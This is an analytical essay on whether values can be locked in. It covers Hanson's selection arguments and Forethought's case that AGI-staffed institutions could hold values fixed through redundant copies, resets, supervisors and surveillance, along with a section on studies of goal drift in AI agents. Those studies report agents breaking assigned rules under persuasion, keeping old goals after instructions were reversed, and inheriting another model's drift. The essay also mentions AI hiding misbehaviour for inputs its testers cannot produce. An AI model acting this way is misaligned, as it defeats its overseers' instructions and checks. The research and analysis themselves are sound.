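# Can any values be kept safe from future change? Value lock-in, sacred values and value insurance

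## What it means for a value to survive, change or be lost

Human values change over the centuries. People have disagreed about whom to obey, whom to marry, which gods to serve and whose suffering counts. On many of these questions, few people now hold the views that were common a thousand years ago. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask whether this change could ever stop, whether anyone should stop it, and what people can do for the things they care about if it continues.

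Devotion to the family line is one value that has faded. People in many past societies took for granted that they had duties to their lineage. They kept up rites for dead ancestors, deferred to the old and married to benefit the family. Such duties persist in places, but for many people little remains of them beyond a surname and a few photographs. In a conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson puts lineage near the top of a list of faded values. The list also includes the old gods, respect for elders, obedience to authority and putting family devotion above romance. Hanson thinks these losses would trouble many people of the past.

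The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Hanson's partner in that conversation, objected that most of those habits served to maintain prosperity and social order. He argued that people worshipped Apollo largely for practical benefits, so a worshipper who learned that the benefits had stopped would give up the god without regret. Hanson answered that most people do not experience their attitudes to marriage, children, nation or death as serving some function. They agree about what happened to these habits but disagree about whether people valued them for their own sake or for their results.

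### Final and instrumental values

A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something she cares about for what it brings. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and believes that there are some in a yellow box. She will want the box at hand, and will lose interest in it if she finds it empty. In one sense her values have changed, but her final value has not, because she likes chocolates as much as before.

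If a farmer honoured his lineage only because kin would feed him in old age, a state pension can replace it and he loses nothing he cared about. If he cared about the lineage itself, a pension can't make up for losing it. He would behave much the same in either case, and he very likely valued it for both reasons.

People also can't tell by introspection which of their values are final. Hanson thinks they know what they do much better than why they do it, and that they can't say whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Lantz also paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to Hanson that instrumental values change a lot while a core beneath them, such as the wish to experience happiness, has hardly changed. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. They disagree about historical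 fact, and in Lantz's account neither offers evidence.

### Change and drift

Value change is any shift in what a person, a group or a civilisation cares about, whether or not anyone would approve of it. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, meaning that they can and typically do change over a life. She describes several ways this happens, including what she calls replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same matter, as when Anna, who ate meat, comes to think that animals count morally and gives it up. In development, a new value joins the existing ones without displacing any, as when Bob, who prizes courage, comes to prize compassion too. An example of refinement is Clara, who once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things and now thinks that it also forbids deceiving people without literally lying.

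A change in values counts only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts, and if it could have gone another way. The second condition is Ammann's answer to the idea that children already hold their adult values in latent form. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a state monopoly on force because it keeps the peace. Which view she comes to hold depends partly on what she lives through and which ideas she meets.

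Ammann's shortest argument rests on the limits of human minds. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so everyone eventually meets situations on which they have no view, and she argues that forming one is a change of values. One of her examples is modern contraception, which raised new questions about sex, marriage and the position of women. The argument is weaker if people can base their view of something new on a value they already have. Someone who cares about suffering can judge whether a new technology causes any without acquiring a new value. Ammann would count extending an old value to a new issue as change, while a believer in fixed values would say that only the application is new.

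She addresses that belief as a theory that shallow values come and go in the service of fundamental ones that never change. She objects that one can always posit a further value behind any change. For example, someone might want a box for the chocolates in it, the chocolates because they are tasty food, and tasty food for pleasure. A theory that can fit every observation explains nothing. If Garry comes to love poetry, learning that he was after pleasure all along tells us little and doesn't help us predict whether he will take to jazz. This is a good objection to inventing fixed values after the fact, but it is weaker against someone like Grace, who names happiness beforehand and accepts that history could prove her wrong.

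A society's values can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because the old die and the young grow up with other views. Hanson attributes past changes mostly to cultural evolution, in which some beliefs and practices become more common because people copy them more than their rivals, or because the people who hold them multiply faster.

John Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* proposes a field that would systematically study how values will or should change, taking its name from axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. The field would map the values that human and post-human civilisations might come to hold, and how they might move from one set of values to another. Danaher compares this work to scenario planning and does not promise forecasts. He thinks it is worthwhile because people who study the long-term future often imagine enormous changes in technology but hardly any in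 values, although history gives them little reason to expect such stability. For a very long time, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to men who owned property, a view that lost its standing over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Danaher adds that even someone who believes in timeless moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of them varies over time.

Value drift is value change that no one chose and that the earlier holders would not endorse. The end of slavery was not drift, however much slaveholders hated it, because abolitionists fought for it. The fading of the lineage fits the first condition fairly well, since in most places nobody set out to cause it. The second condition is harder to apply because it depends on what dead people would have thought of the present, and on how long we imagine them thinking about it. Mowshowitz expects that most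 people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson offers his list as a reason to doubt this. Nobody can run the test, so people who call a change "drift" are usually judging it as well. Ammann points out that in one influential theory of rational choice, an agent maximises a fixed utility function (a numerical score of how much it wants each outcome), so any change in its values counts as undesirable or irrational.

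### Lock-in

Value lock-in is the opposite condition, a state in which the values that steer the long-term future can no longer be altered. This definition closely follows the one-sentence entry in EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a page on a discussion site for effective altruists. It does not specify how long the state must last, how certain its permanence must be, or whose values steer the future.

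"Can no longer" is the most problematic phrase. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a similar test, counting key aspects of a civilisation's future as locked in once they are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, in an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, objected that this requires distinguishing what a civilisation cannot change from what it does not want to change. That distinction has little meaning if someone builds AI systems that are averse to a certain change and hands them control. William MacAskill raises the same difficulty about human rulers in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People in power might shape society in one way indefinitely, even though they could change their minds at any moment. MacAskill regards this as a central case of lock-in, but a test of impossibility excludes it.

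Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, therefore defines the term by probability. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with any of many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt one from outside it. The paper applies the term to states that last for at least millions of years. The probability is what an imagined observer would estimate after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, while still treating the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance.

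This definition settles more than the one-sentence version does, but it also lets in some odd cases. A world in which the powerless majority changed its values every generation would count as lock-in as long as the powerful kept theirs. The definition also puts no number on "much smaller", and MacAskill, who thinks it the best definition he knows, concludes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other large and predictable effects of early events on later ones. The three authors admit that their definition does not distinguish a person who rashly freezes his current opinions from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. Ord and others hope for something like the second, through a "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

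Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, has tried to make the idea measurable. It defines a feature of the world as locked in if it stays constant, within error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China qualifies, even though not every brick is still in its original place. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the organisation's founder suggests that "much later" means centuries, millennia or longer, and concedes that the definition is a bit vague. The definition doesn't include probability, so a feature that lasted by luck counts as much as one that nothing could have dislodged. The error bounds are a deeper problem, because Formation Research sets them, case by case, at the range within which people would still call the feature fundamentally the same. That is tolerable for a wall, but people dispute whether a value such as family honour is still the same.

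### The ladder of abstraction

Danaher says that people may stay committed to an abstract value such as justice while their conception of it changes, for example to include progressive taxation. One can say either that the value has survived or that it has changed. Hanson, talking with Grace, described this ambiguity at increasingly general levels. Someone who likes a particular song might accept its disappearance as long as people still like hip hop. She might then accept the end of hip hop if people still like music, and the end of music if they still enjoy something complex, difficult and impressive that allows for skill and expression.

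Family honour has such a ladder too. The lowest rung might be offerings at the household shrine, followed by loyalty to the lineage, devotion to one's family, and caring more about some people than about others. In many places people no longer make the offerings, but partiality towards one's own is not in danger anywhere. Whether the value has survived therefore depends on which rung we mean.

Hanson sees no principle for picking one, and it bothers him. Part of the reason is that economists infer what people want from what they choose, and choices reveal preferences precisely only for options close to those people have faced. No one has ever had to choose between keeping music and replacing it with some unknown art of equal difficulty, so past behaviour doesn't show which they would prefer. Hanson has no strong intuition about it either.

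Grace replied that there is a principle, which is that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value. She had already given an example where it works. She enjoys broccoli, and she likes eating food she enjoys. She would not mind coming to like different foods, but she would mind no longer enjoying what she eats, and she knows this about herself without a general theory.

The reply seems right for people who know what they value. Someone who loves a song and also loves music has a reason to want both to last, and she doesn't have to decide which one she really loves. But Grace agrees with Hanson that people often don't know what they value. She thinks she can still judge some futures. If nothing ever happened in a future except that a number in a ledger grew, she is fairly sure it would lack whatever she cares about, even though she can't say exactly what that is. Extreme cases like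 this are easier to judge than those in the middle of the ladder, where something recognisable remains and something else has gone.

If we describe a value so abstractly that it would survive any change, it no longer gives people much guidance about what to do. Ammann observes that a friend who tells Garry in detail what she finds marvellous in a poem gives him a reason to try poetry, while a friend who calls it an effective strategy for seeking pleasure does not. Still, some philosophers find something worth wanting even at the most abstract level. Danaher cites Samuel Scheffler, who holds that we want the things we now value to continue into the future, and Seana Shiffrin, who adds that we also want the practice of valuing things to continue. By Shiffrin's standard, a future where people cared passionately about things no one alive today would recognise would still preserve something we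 want, because people would still value things.

### Three questions and four positions

Disputes about the future of values often mix up three questions: whether anyone can hold values fixed over very long times, whether anyone should, and whether people today can protect some of what they care about if values change anyway. Grace asked Hanson whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget the things that matter to us. Hanson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. Feasibility concerns the first question and fairness the second, and Hanson could be right about one and wrong about the other.

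The third question is about value insurance, an arrangement that people make now to limit the damage to what they value if later people hold different values. Like fire insurance, it does not prevent the event it covers. A person who is certain that her great-grandchildren will not care about her language could still endow an archive for it. She might also try a moral trade, an exchange that leaves parties with different values each better off by their own values. Such trades are harder to make when people regard a value as sacred, because they refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods.

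Four positions recur. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, would make it feasible to keep a wide variety of values fixed for millions of years or more. Hanson expects competition and changing circumstances to keep reshaping values. In Overcoming Bias' *More On Evolved Values*, he recalls, and partly revises, his prediction that our descendants will come to know that they simply value having more descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as Hanson summarises them in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, think that happy or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare among the possible ones and unlikely to result from any given process of training or selection. This leads to the view that even a small change in values could lose most of what matters. Others hold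 that later people should be free to revise our values, as we have revised those of our ancestors.

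## The case that advanced AI could hold values fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case for permanence in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would let people store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information, and build AI-staffed institutions that pursue those values faithfully until something outside stops them. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the countries that hold most of the world's wealth and weapons founded it together and made it strong enough to resist attack. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is, and they think some versions would be a catastrophe.

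*Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) assumes stable, goal-oriented AGI and asks whether such an agent could fix its goals permanently. The later joint paper also has to argue for the stability, and it expresses less confidence in that part than in the rest.

### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, and none has come close. The three authors argue that those regimes fell for reasons that might not apply after AGI. They discuss four of these reasons but don't claim that the list is complete.

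The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government, or something equally extensive, would leave no outsiders. AGI wouldn't create one by itself, but it might make one easier to agree on. Rival powers could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them and give those systems the power to enforce it.

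Ageing and death can also change a society's values, because a dead ruler's successor may have other ideas and a democracy's electorate turns over. Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not age, and spare copies would protect them from accidents and assassins. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when cited, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and ending death would not by itself make a regime last much longer.

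New technology can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which rewarded hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every major technology. The authors think it could end much earlier if one coalition were already dominant and could make as many loyal AI workers as it liked, because no single invention would then let a weak rival overtake it.

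The last cause is revolt from within. Most coups need soldiers or police who join in or stand aside, and AI systems that shared the regime's goals would do neither. A revolt against loyal forces would fail if the gap in power were wide enough.

Two of these answers rely specifically on AI, because it supplies staff who do not die or defect. The other two, and the second half of the answer on revolt, depend on one power or alliance having already won.

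### Keeping the specification intact

The Bible's words have survived, but nobody can ask the people who wrote them about a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose storing minds, which could be emulations of human brains, if that becomes possible, or AI systems that have spent a long time learning how the founders would judge hard cases. Either would be stored as a very large computer file, so the first problem is to keep that file from changing.

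Keeping several copies of the file solves most of the problem. Suppose an institution keeps five copies and compares them once a year, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. At every check the institution adopts the version that most copies share and repairs the rest. This majority vote fails only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, and any given three are all corrupted about once in a million years, so the vote fails about once in 100,000 checks.

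| Copies | Chance that a majority is corrupt at a check | Average wait for a failure with yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 4.4 in 10 billion | 2.3 billion years |

Five copies would almost certainly fail at some point in a million years. Eleven would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of failing over the same period. Because the risk falls exponentially with the number of copies, the authors treat storage as close to solved.

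A reply to a reader of Forethought's paper gives a more realistic calculation of what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. It uses the error rate of ordinary computer memory, roughly 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting the billion years. Storing every bit three times and resetting each group daily to the majority value still leaves about a million errors in the petabyte. With five copies of every bit, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. The calculation then adds five separate sites to allow for earthquakes and careless deletion, which brings the total to 25 times the original size. The scheme needs a working civilisation to supply power and replace old hardware, since no disk would last that long by itself.

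The reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave 96 per cent of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. The author replied that only a few files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need such extensive backups.

All these calculations assume that errors strike copies independently. If a single cause, such as a faulty software update or a saboteur with access to every site, corrupted all the copies together once in a million checks, the failure rate with eleven copies would rise from 4.4 in 10 billion to about one in a million. That is more than 2,000 times higher, and adding copies would not lower it. The paper acknowledges that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults. It proposes spreading copies across the Earth and later across space, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could reach them all. It also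 names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because centralised power might allow a single hack to do damage everywhere.

An intact text can also mean different things to different readers. One of the paper's examples of a value is that civilisation should make its decisions democratically. A thousand perfect copies of that sentence would not settle whether a woman who duplicates her mind a thousand times gets a thousand votes. Comparing the copies would reveal any change in the wording, but this question arises because the world has changed.

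### Carrying the values out

When such a case arises, the institution starts up one of the stored minds in its original state, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. The mind has had no time to drift, but the briefing could sway its ruling. The proposed safeguard is to start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order and let them compare their conclusions. If the ruling depends on the order, the institution knows that something has gone wrong.

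AI systems that can't be reset before every task would do most of the work, because jobs such as engineering depend on remembering earlier work. Learning might change their goals as well as their knowledge. The institution could reset them often, test them in simulated crises and have copies that had learned less supervise copies that had learned more. In research, for example, a supervisor that knew only the basics of a subject would have to approve every new design. Inspecting an AI's internal computations could help catch one that planned to misbehave only on an input its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number.

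If some line of thought kept unsettling the systems' values, the institution could forbid it. Even incoherent values could survive if nobody were allowed to do the philosophy that would expose the incoherence. The authors mention this as an extreme measure and hope that few institutions would take it. They acknowledge a related problem with their milder safeguards. A supervisor that has learned less will tend to object when a better-informed system changes its mind, whether the change is a corruption or an improvement, so safeguards against drift also make it harder for the institution to learn that it was wrong.

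All of this requires AI that has the intended goals. Giving an AI those goals is known as the alignment problem, and nobody had solved it when the authors wrote. They think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the AI only has to match humans. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods, and its founders might accept a close approximation to their values. If alignment proves too hard, the authors think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary politics is to continue.

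A commenter on Forethought's paper described a case that would get past many of these safeguards. A civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in that civilisation. The other systems approve the design unanimously, and from then on the civilisation produces something other than pleasure. This is the same problem of correlated errors, but in reasoning rather than storage. A co-author replied that a civilisation could repeat its thinking under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. He agreed that whether it is thinking correctly will remain an open question for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values.

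The same commenter objected that feasibility is the wrong question, because if the only workable method of lock-in wasted 99 per cent of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. The paper does not estimate how much value lock-in would lose.

### Preventing disruption

The third step is about whether anything could remove an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters probably could not. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust cleared. The ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in a billion years or two, which leaves ample time to move.

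Human opponents would face surveillance. "AGI and Lock-in" estimates the cost of assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Computing has become much cheaper since the first computers, and a society with AGI would be far richer, so even this extreme measure would take up a small part of its output. The paper suggests that it would probably be unnecessary. The institution might need only to stop people from building weapons of worldwide destruction and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Ordinary people could still vote on how to live, if the founders had wanted that.

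Aliens are the main exception, since they could be as strong as the institution when the two first meet. The authors expect that meeting to be billions of years away.

They are most confident about the first and third steps, storage and defence. On faithful execution, they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They feel surest that stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Few people would choose such a society, and their confidence drops if the society has to keep learning. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

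### Long lives, designed descendants and fixed preferences

William MacAskill popularized a version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that people in power could extend their values much further than before by building AGI agents that share their goals, by specifying an AGI's goals directly, or by uploading their own minds to computers. If one set of values came to dominate the world, it would also have no rival left to displace it.

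MacAskill has since added to the list in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which he summarises in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. His first mechanism is a constitution that an AGI understands and enforces. Its makers store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that its working versions have kept their goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution, and treating their answer as final.

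Very long lives could also hold values fixed, for digital minds and perhaps for people. So could choosing the preferences of later generations. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and thinks parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. People may also learn to alter their own minds, so that a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith. Finally, if stars are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first holds them can keep them, and the first division of space will shape everything that follows.

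Apart from the constitution, these mechanisms don't need a single world power. A thousand separate communities could each fix the preferences of their own children. But they would need protection from one another, which is why ease of defence matters so much to MacAskill's case. One reader asked whether natural selection would resume among many immortal powers with conflicting values, a question that belongs to the case for competition. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but he puts the chance that AI begins to improve explosively within ten years at over one in three, and thinks many of the mechanisms would then follow quickly, one after another.

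### A guard on every space probe

Some people who worry about lock-in now propose a limited form of it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) takes up an idea from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry an AI far more capable than any human, and this AI would remain the dominant power in any colony the probe founded. It would enforce a short code: respect other people's property, do nothing that could destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Any probe the colony sent onward would have to carry a copy of the AI. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

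The proposal assumes that distance would make punishment useless, since news that a colony in another galaxy had begun to build something terrible might take millions of years to arrive. It also assumes that colonies will drift apart culturally and that, across billions of galaxies, some are bound to go badly wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had argued that each expedition could instead carry stable values and stay true to the original. Both views can be right, because the nightwatchman would hold a few rules fixed and let other values change.

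Its authors call this a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to amend could block moral progress everywhere, while a narrow or easily amended one would let rogues get around it. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could affect all the colonies at once. Varying the designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one is faulty. The authors would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. They also suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach, though after that nobody could prevent astronomical suffering in an isolated galaxy.

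### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson doubts most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, yet people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots".

The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks. A firm's values change because new people keep replacing the old ones and because it has to please customers who could go elsewhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to remove these causes, with staff who never leave and an institution that has no competitors. A counterexample would be an organisation whose values changed even though it kept the same members and faced no rivals. Individual people come closer to that, and Hanson rightly mentions that their values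 change over a lifetime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute this to ageing, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. They expect designers to be able to spare AI the first three. AI would still encounter new arguments, because any capable AI has to learn.

The decay of software is a better objection, but to a different step of the argument. Even if someone copies an old program's bits carefully, it can stop working because the machines and other programs around it have changed. A stored set of values could likewise stay intact but no longer fit the world it is used to judge. The paper's answer is the freshly started judge. An institution that didn't trust its judges could instead stop the world from changing, which would work but cause stagnation.

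Hanson also doubts that AI will keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched. If it did, the institution could lock in its values just by protecting the file that held them. In the discussion of Forethought's paper, a co-author said he had mostly written with the harder case in mind, in which an AI's goals are spread through its habits of thought, as human goals seem to be. The resets, votes and supervisors are meant for that case. They should work well against random drift, because copies that drift in different directions will outvote one another. They are less reliable when the same experience changes every copy in the same way. The argument for lock-in still holds if an AI's goals aren't separate from the rest of its mind, but the institution would have to choose between learning less and accepting some risk that its values will change.

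His last objection to the takeover is that stable values last only if their holder can impose them everywhere. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate for this is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not really be locked in "forever". The two sides hardly disagree about aliens, because the three authors count a few million years as lock-in.

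The paper's argument about takeover relies on agreement among most of the great powers, which is a different route from the one Hanson attacks. In the discussion thread, one author gave this a "non-trivial probability". He added that a world of several powers might settle on a stable compromise or freeze with each power secure behind its defences. He conceded that he believes this largely because it sounds plausible and he has heard no great argument for any particular alternative.

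The paper does argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, for example, the probability of avoiding a stable state for 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Hanson could reply that the chance may not be fixed, and that healthy competition might keep it close to zero. The paper responds that if stable states have become permanently very unlikely, something has already stabilised. But in that case competition has stabilised, and values could keep changing under it for as long as Hanson expects.

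Hanson worries more about MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill wants institutions that can restrain competition between nations and allow time for a long reflection. Hanson thinks any power strong enough to do that could impose the permanent values MacAskill fears. His objection applies with more force to the nightwatchman proposal, made four years later, because it would put such a power in charge of every inhabited star system.

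### Tests of goal drift in AI agents

Since 2025 researchers have tested whether AI agents, language models that act through software tools, keep an assigned goal during long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News stories and emails from investors then pushed for the opposite goal, such as profit, but never ordered the agent to switch. The drift score was the share of its budget that an agent put into goal-aligned stocks in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum.

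With brief instructions, the scores over 30 simulated quarters ran from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Firmly telling the agent to ignore everything else removed most of the drift. In a harder version, the agent pursued one goal as a temporary means and then had to return to its main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old holdings. Some of these runs began with over 90,000 tokens (word fragments) of pursuing the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The researchers suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, because filling the same length of text with a single repeated token caused much less drift, but they called this evidence only suggestive.

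Menon, Saebo and colleagues found in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) that newer models drift much less in the same simulation. Of the models they tested, all but GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and gave them its record. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In another test, the researchers rewrote the original instructions halfway through to reverse the goal. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. So a model can fail to hold an assigned goal because it follows what it sees in the record too closely.

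These results support the safeguard in *AGI and Lock-in* of starting judges afresh, but they count against letting a supervisor read the full record of the system it supervises. Giving the supervisor a short summary instead also has risks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, reports that compressing an agent's record to save space can silently lose instructions.

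Values learned in training seem to last better than instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule put speed ahead of security, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it kept to the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency in two other conflicts, though Grok Code Fast 1 could be persuaded to stop protecting privacy. This evidence suggests that founders who wanted to fix values would do better to train them into an AI than to write them down as instructions. But anyone who can write comments in the code can also get a rule broken by appealing to a trained value.

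Over very long periods, the most important question is whether drift accumulates. If each step moves an agent a little in a random direction, its typical distance from its goal grows with the square root of the number of steps, without limit. If something pulls the agent back whenever it strays, the distance levels off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found levelling off in three small or medium-sized open models. It measured how far each model's predicted words differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn. Reminders of the goal lowered the level at which one model settled from 20.4 to 17.6 on the paper's scale. However, the conversations lasted only around ten turns, and the pull may have come from the goal still being in the text.

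Models' behavior looks less orderly in longer runs. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models usually make a profit when they run a simulated vending-machine business for over 20 million tokens, but every model has some runs in which it suddenly falls into a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. An average over many runs would hide these failures, and a supervisor watching for gradual change could miss them.

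Researchers also have no standard measure for telling drift from sensible adjustment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence, as its commanders want, with one that has misread their intent. An institution meant to last for millions of years would need such a measure from the start.

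These tests are very far from showing that such an institution would work. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that arrive in written instructions, and they warn that their simulation is too simple for comparing future models. An agent could pass all 240 runs and still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, an agent that made one comparable decision a day for a million years would fail about 365 times. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would not depend on any single agent, and its votes and resets could catch nearly all of these failures if they were independent. But one agent's failure might spread to others, as GPT-4o mini's drift did to the models that inherited it.

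## The case that competition and circumstance wear values away

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could keep its values because it would have no rivals. Few holders of values have been in that position. A farming village that honoured its ancestors had neighbours who might outbreed it, conquer it or convert its children, and its own customs affected how well it withstood them. Customs that helped villages grow became more common, whether or not anybody wanted them to.

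The selection argument generalises from cases like this. What people value affects how many children they raise, how much they own and how often others imitate them. If values vary, and if children and imitators acquire them fairly reliably, a growing share of the population will hold the values that spread best. People may dislike this change, but their dislike won't slow it unless they act together to stop it.

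### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that one group grows at a yearly rate *a* and everyone else grows at a rate *b*. Call the size of the group divided by the size of everyone else its odds. The odds then follow a simple rule:

log odds after *t* years = log odds at the start + (*a* − *b*) × *t*

A group that grows 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else takes about 920 years to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Over that time, the natural logarithm of its odds rises from about −4.6 (odds of 1 to 99) to about +4.6 (odds of 99 to 1). That is an increase of 9.2, at 0.01 a year.

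| Yearly growth advantage | From 1% to half the population | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
| 1 percentage point | 460 years | 920 years |
| 3.5 percentage points | 130 years | 260 years |

People living through the early part of such a takeover would hardly notice it. With a 1-point advantage, the group still makes up only 7 per cent of the population after 200 years.

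The rule also covers imitation. If members of the group win over outsiders at a steady rate whenever the two mix, the log odds again rise by the same amount every year. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson gives an example that combines births and conversions, drawing on the sociologist Rodney Stark's study of how Christianity grew in the Roman Empire. By the figures Hanson quotes, there were about a thousand Christians in the year 100, and their number doubled every 20 years for three centuries, which would bring it to about 33 million. Christians who married outsiders insisted on raising the children as Christians. Christians also nursed the sick during epidemics, which won converts, and rescued infants whom other Romans had left to die.

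Hanson thinks the Amish could do the same. They have doubled every 20 years since 1905, and two more centuries at that rate would turn 400,000 people into about 400 million. That would still be only 5 per cent of the world's population if there were 8 billion other people. The Amish would reach half the total in about 290 years if the number of others stayed the same, or in about 220 years if it shrank by 1 per cent a year.

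These sums assume that the growth gap stays constant and that nobody leaves. If a group grows 1 percentage point a year faster than its surroundings but loses 0.2 per cent of its members to them each year, its share of the population levels off at 80 per cent. If it loses more than 1 per cent a year, it dwindles. So Hanson puts great weight on how insular a group is. The Mormons had a distinctive culture and large families in 1900, but in the twentieth century their church decided to integrate them into American life. He says their birth rate now follows the national one with a lag of about 20 years and is falling just as fast.

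### From foragers to farmers, and partly back

Hanson's main historical example is the change from foraging to farming. In his account, selection turned foragers into farmers, who were more inclined towards work, self-control, religion, war, domination and large families. In *Our Big Oops*, he suggests that people have been reverting to forager ways since wealth, health and peace relaxed the pressure. They travel more, take more leisure, favour democracy and are more promiscuous. They also fight, work and worship less and have fewer children.

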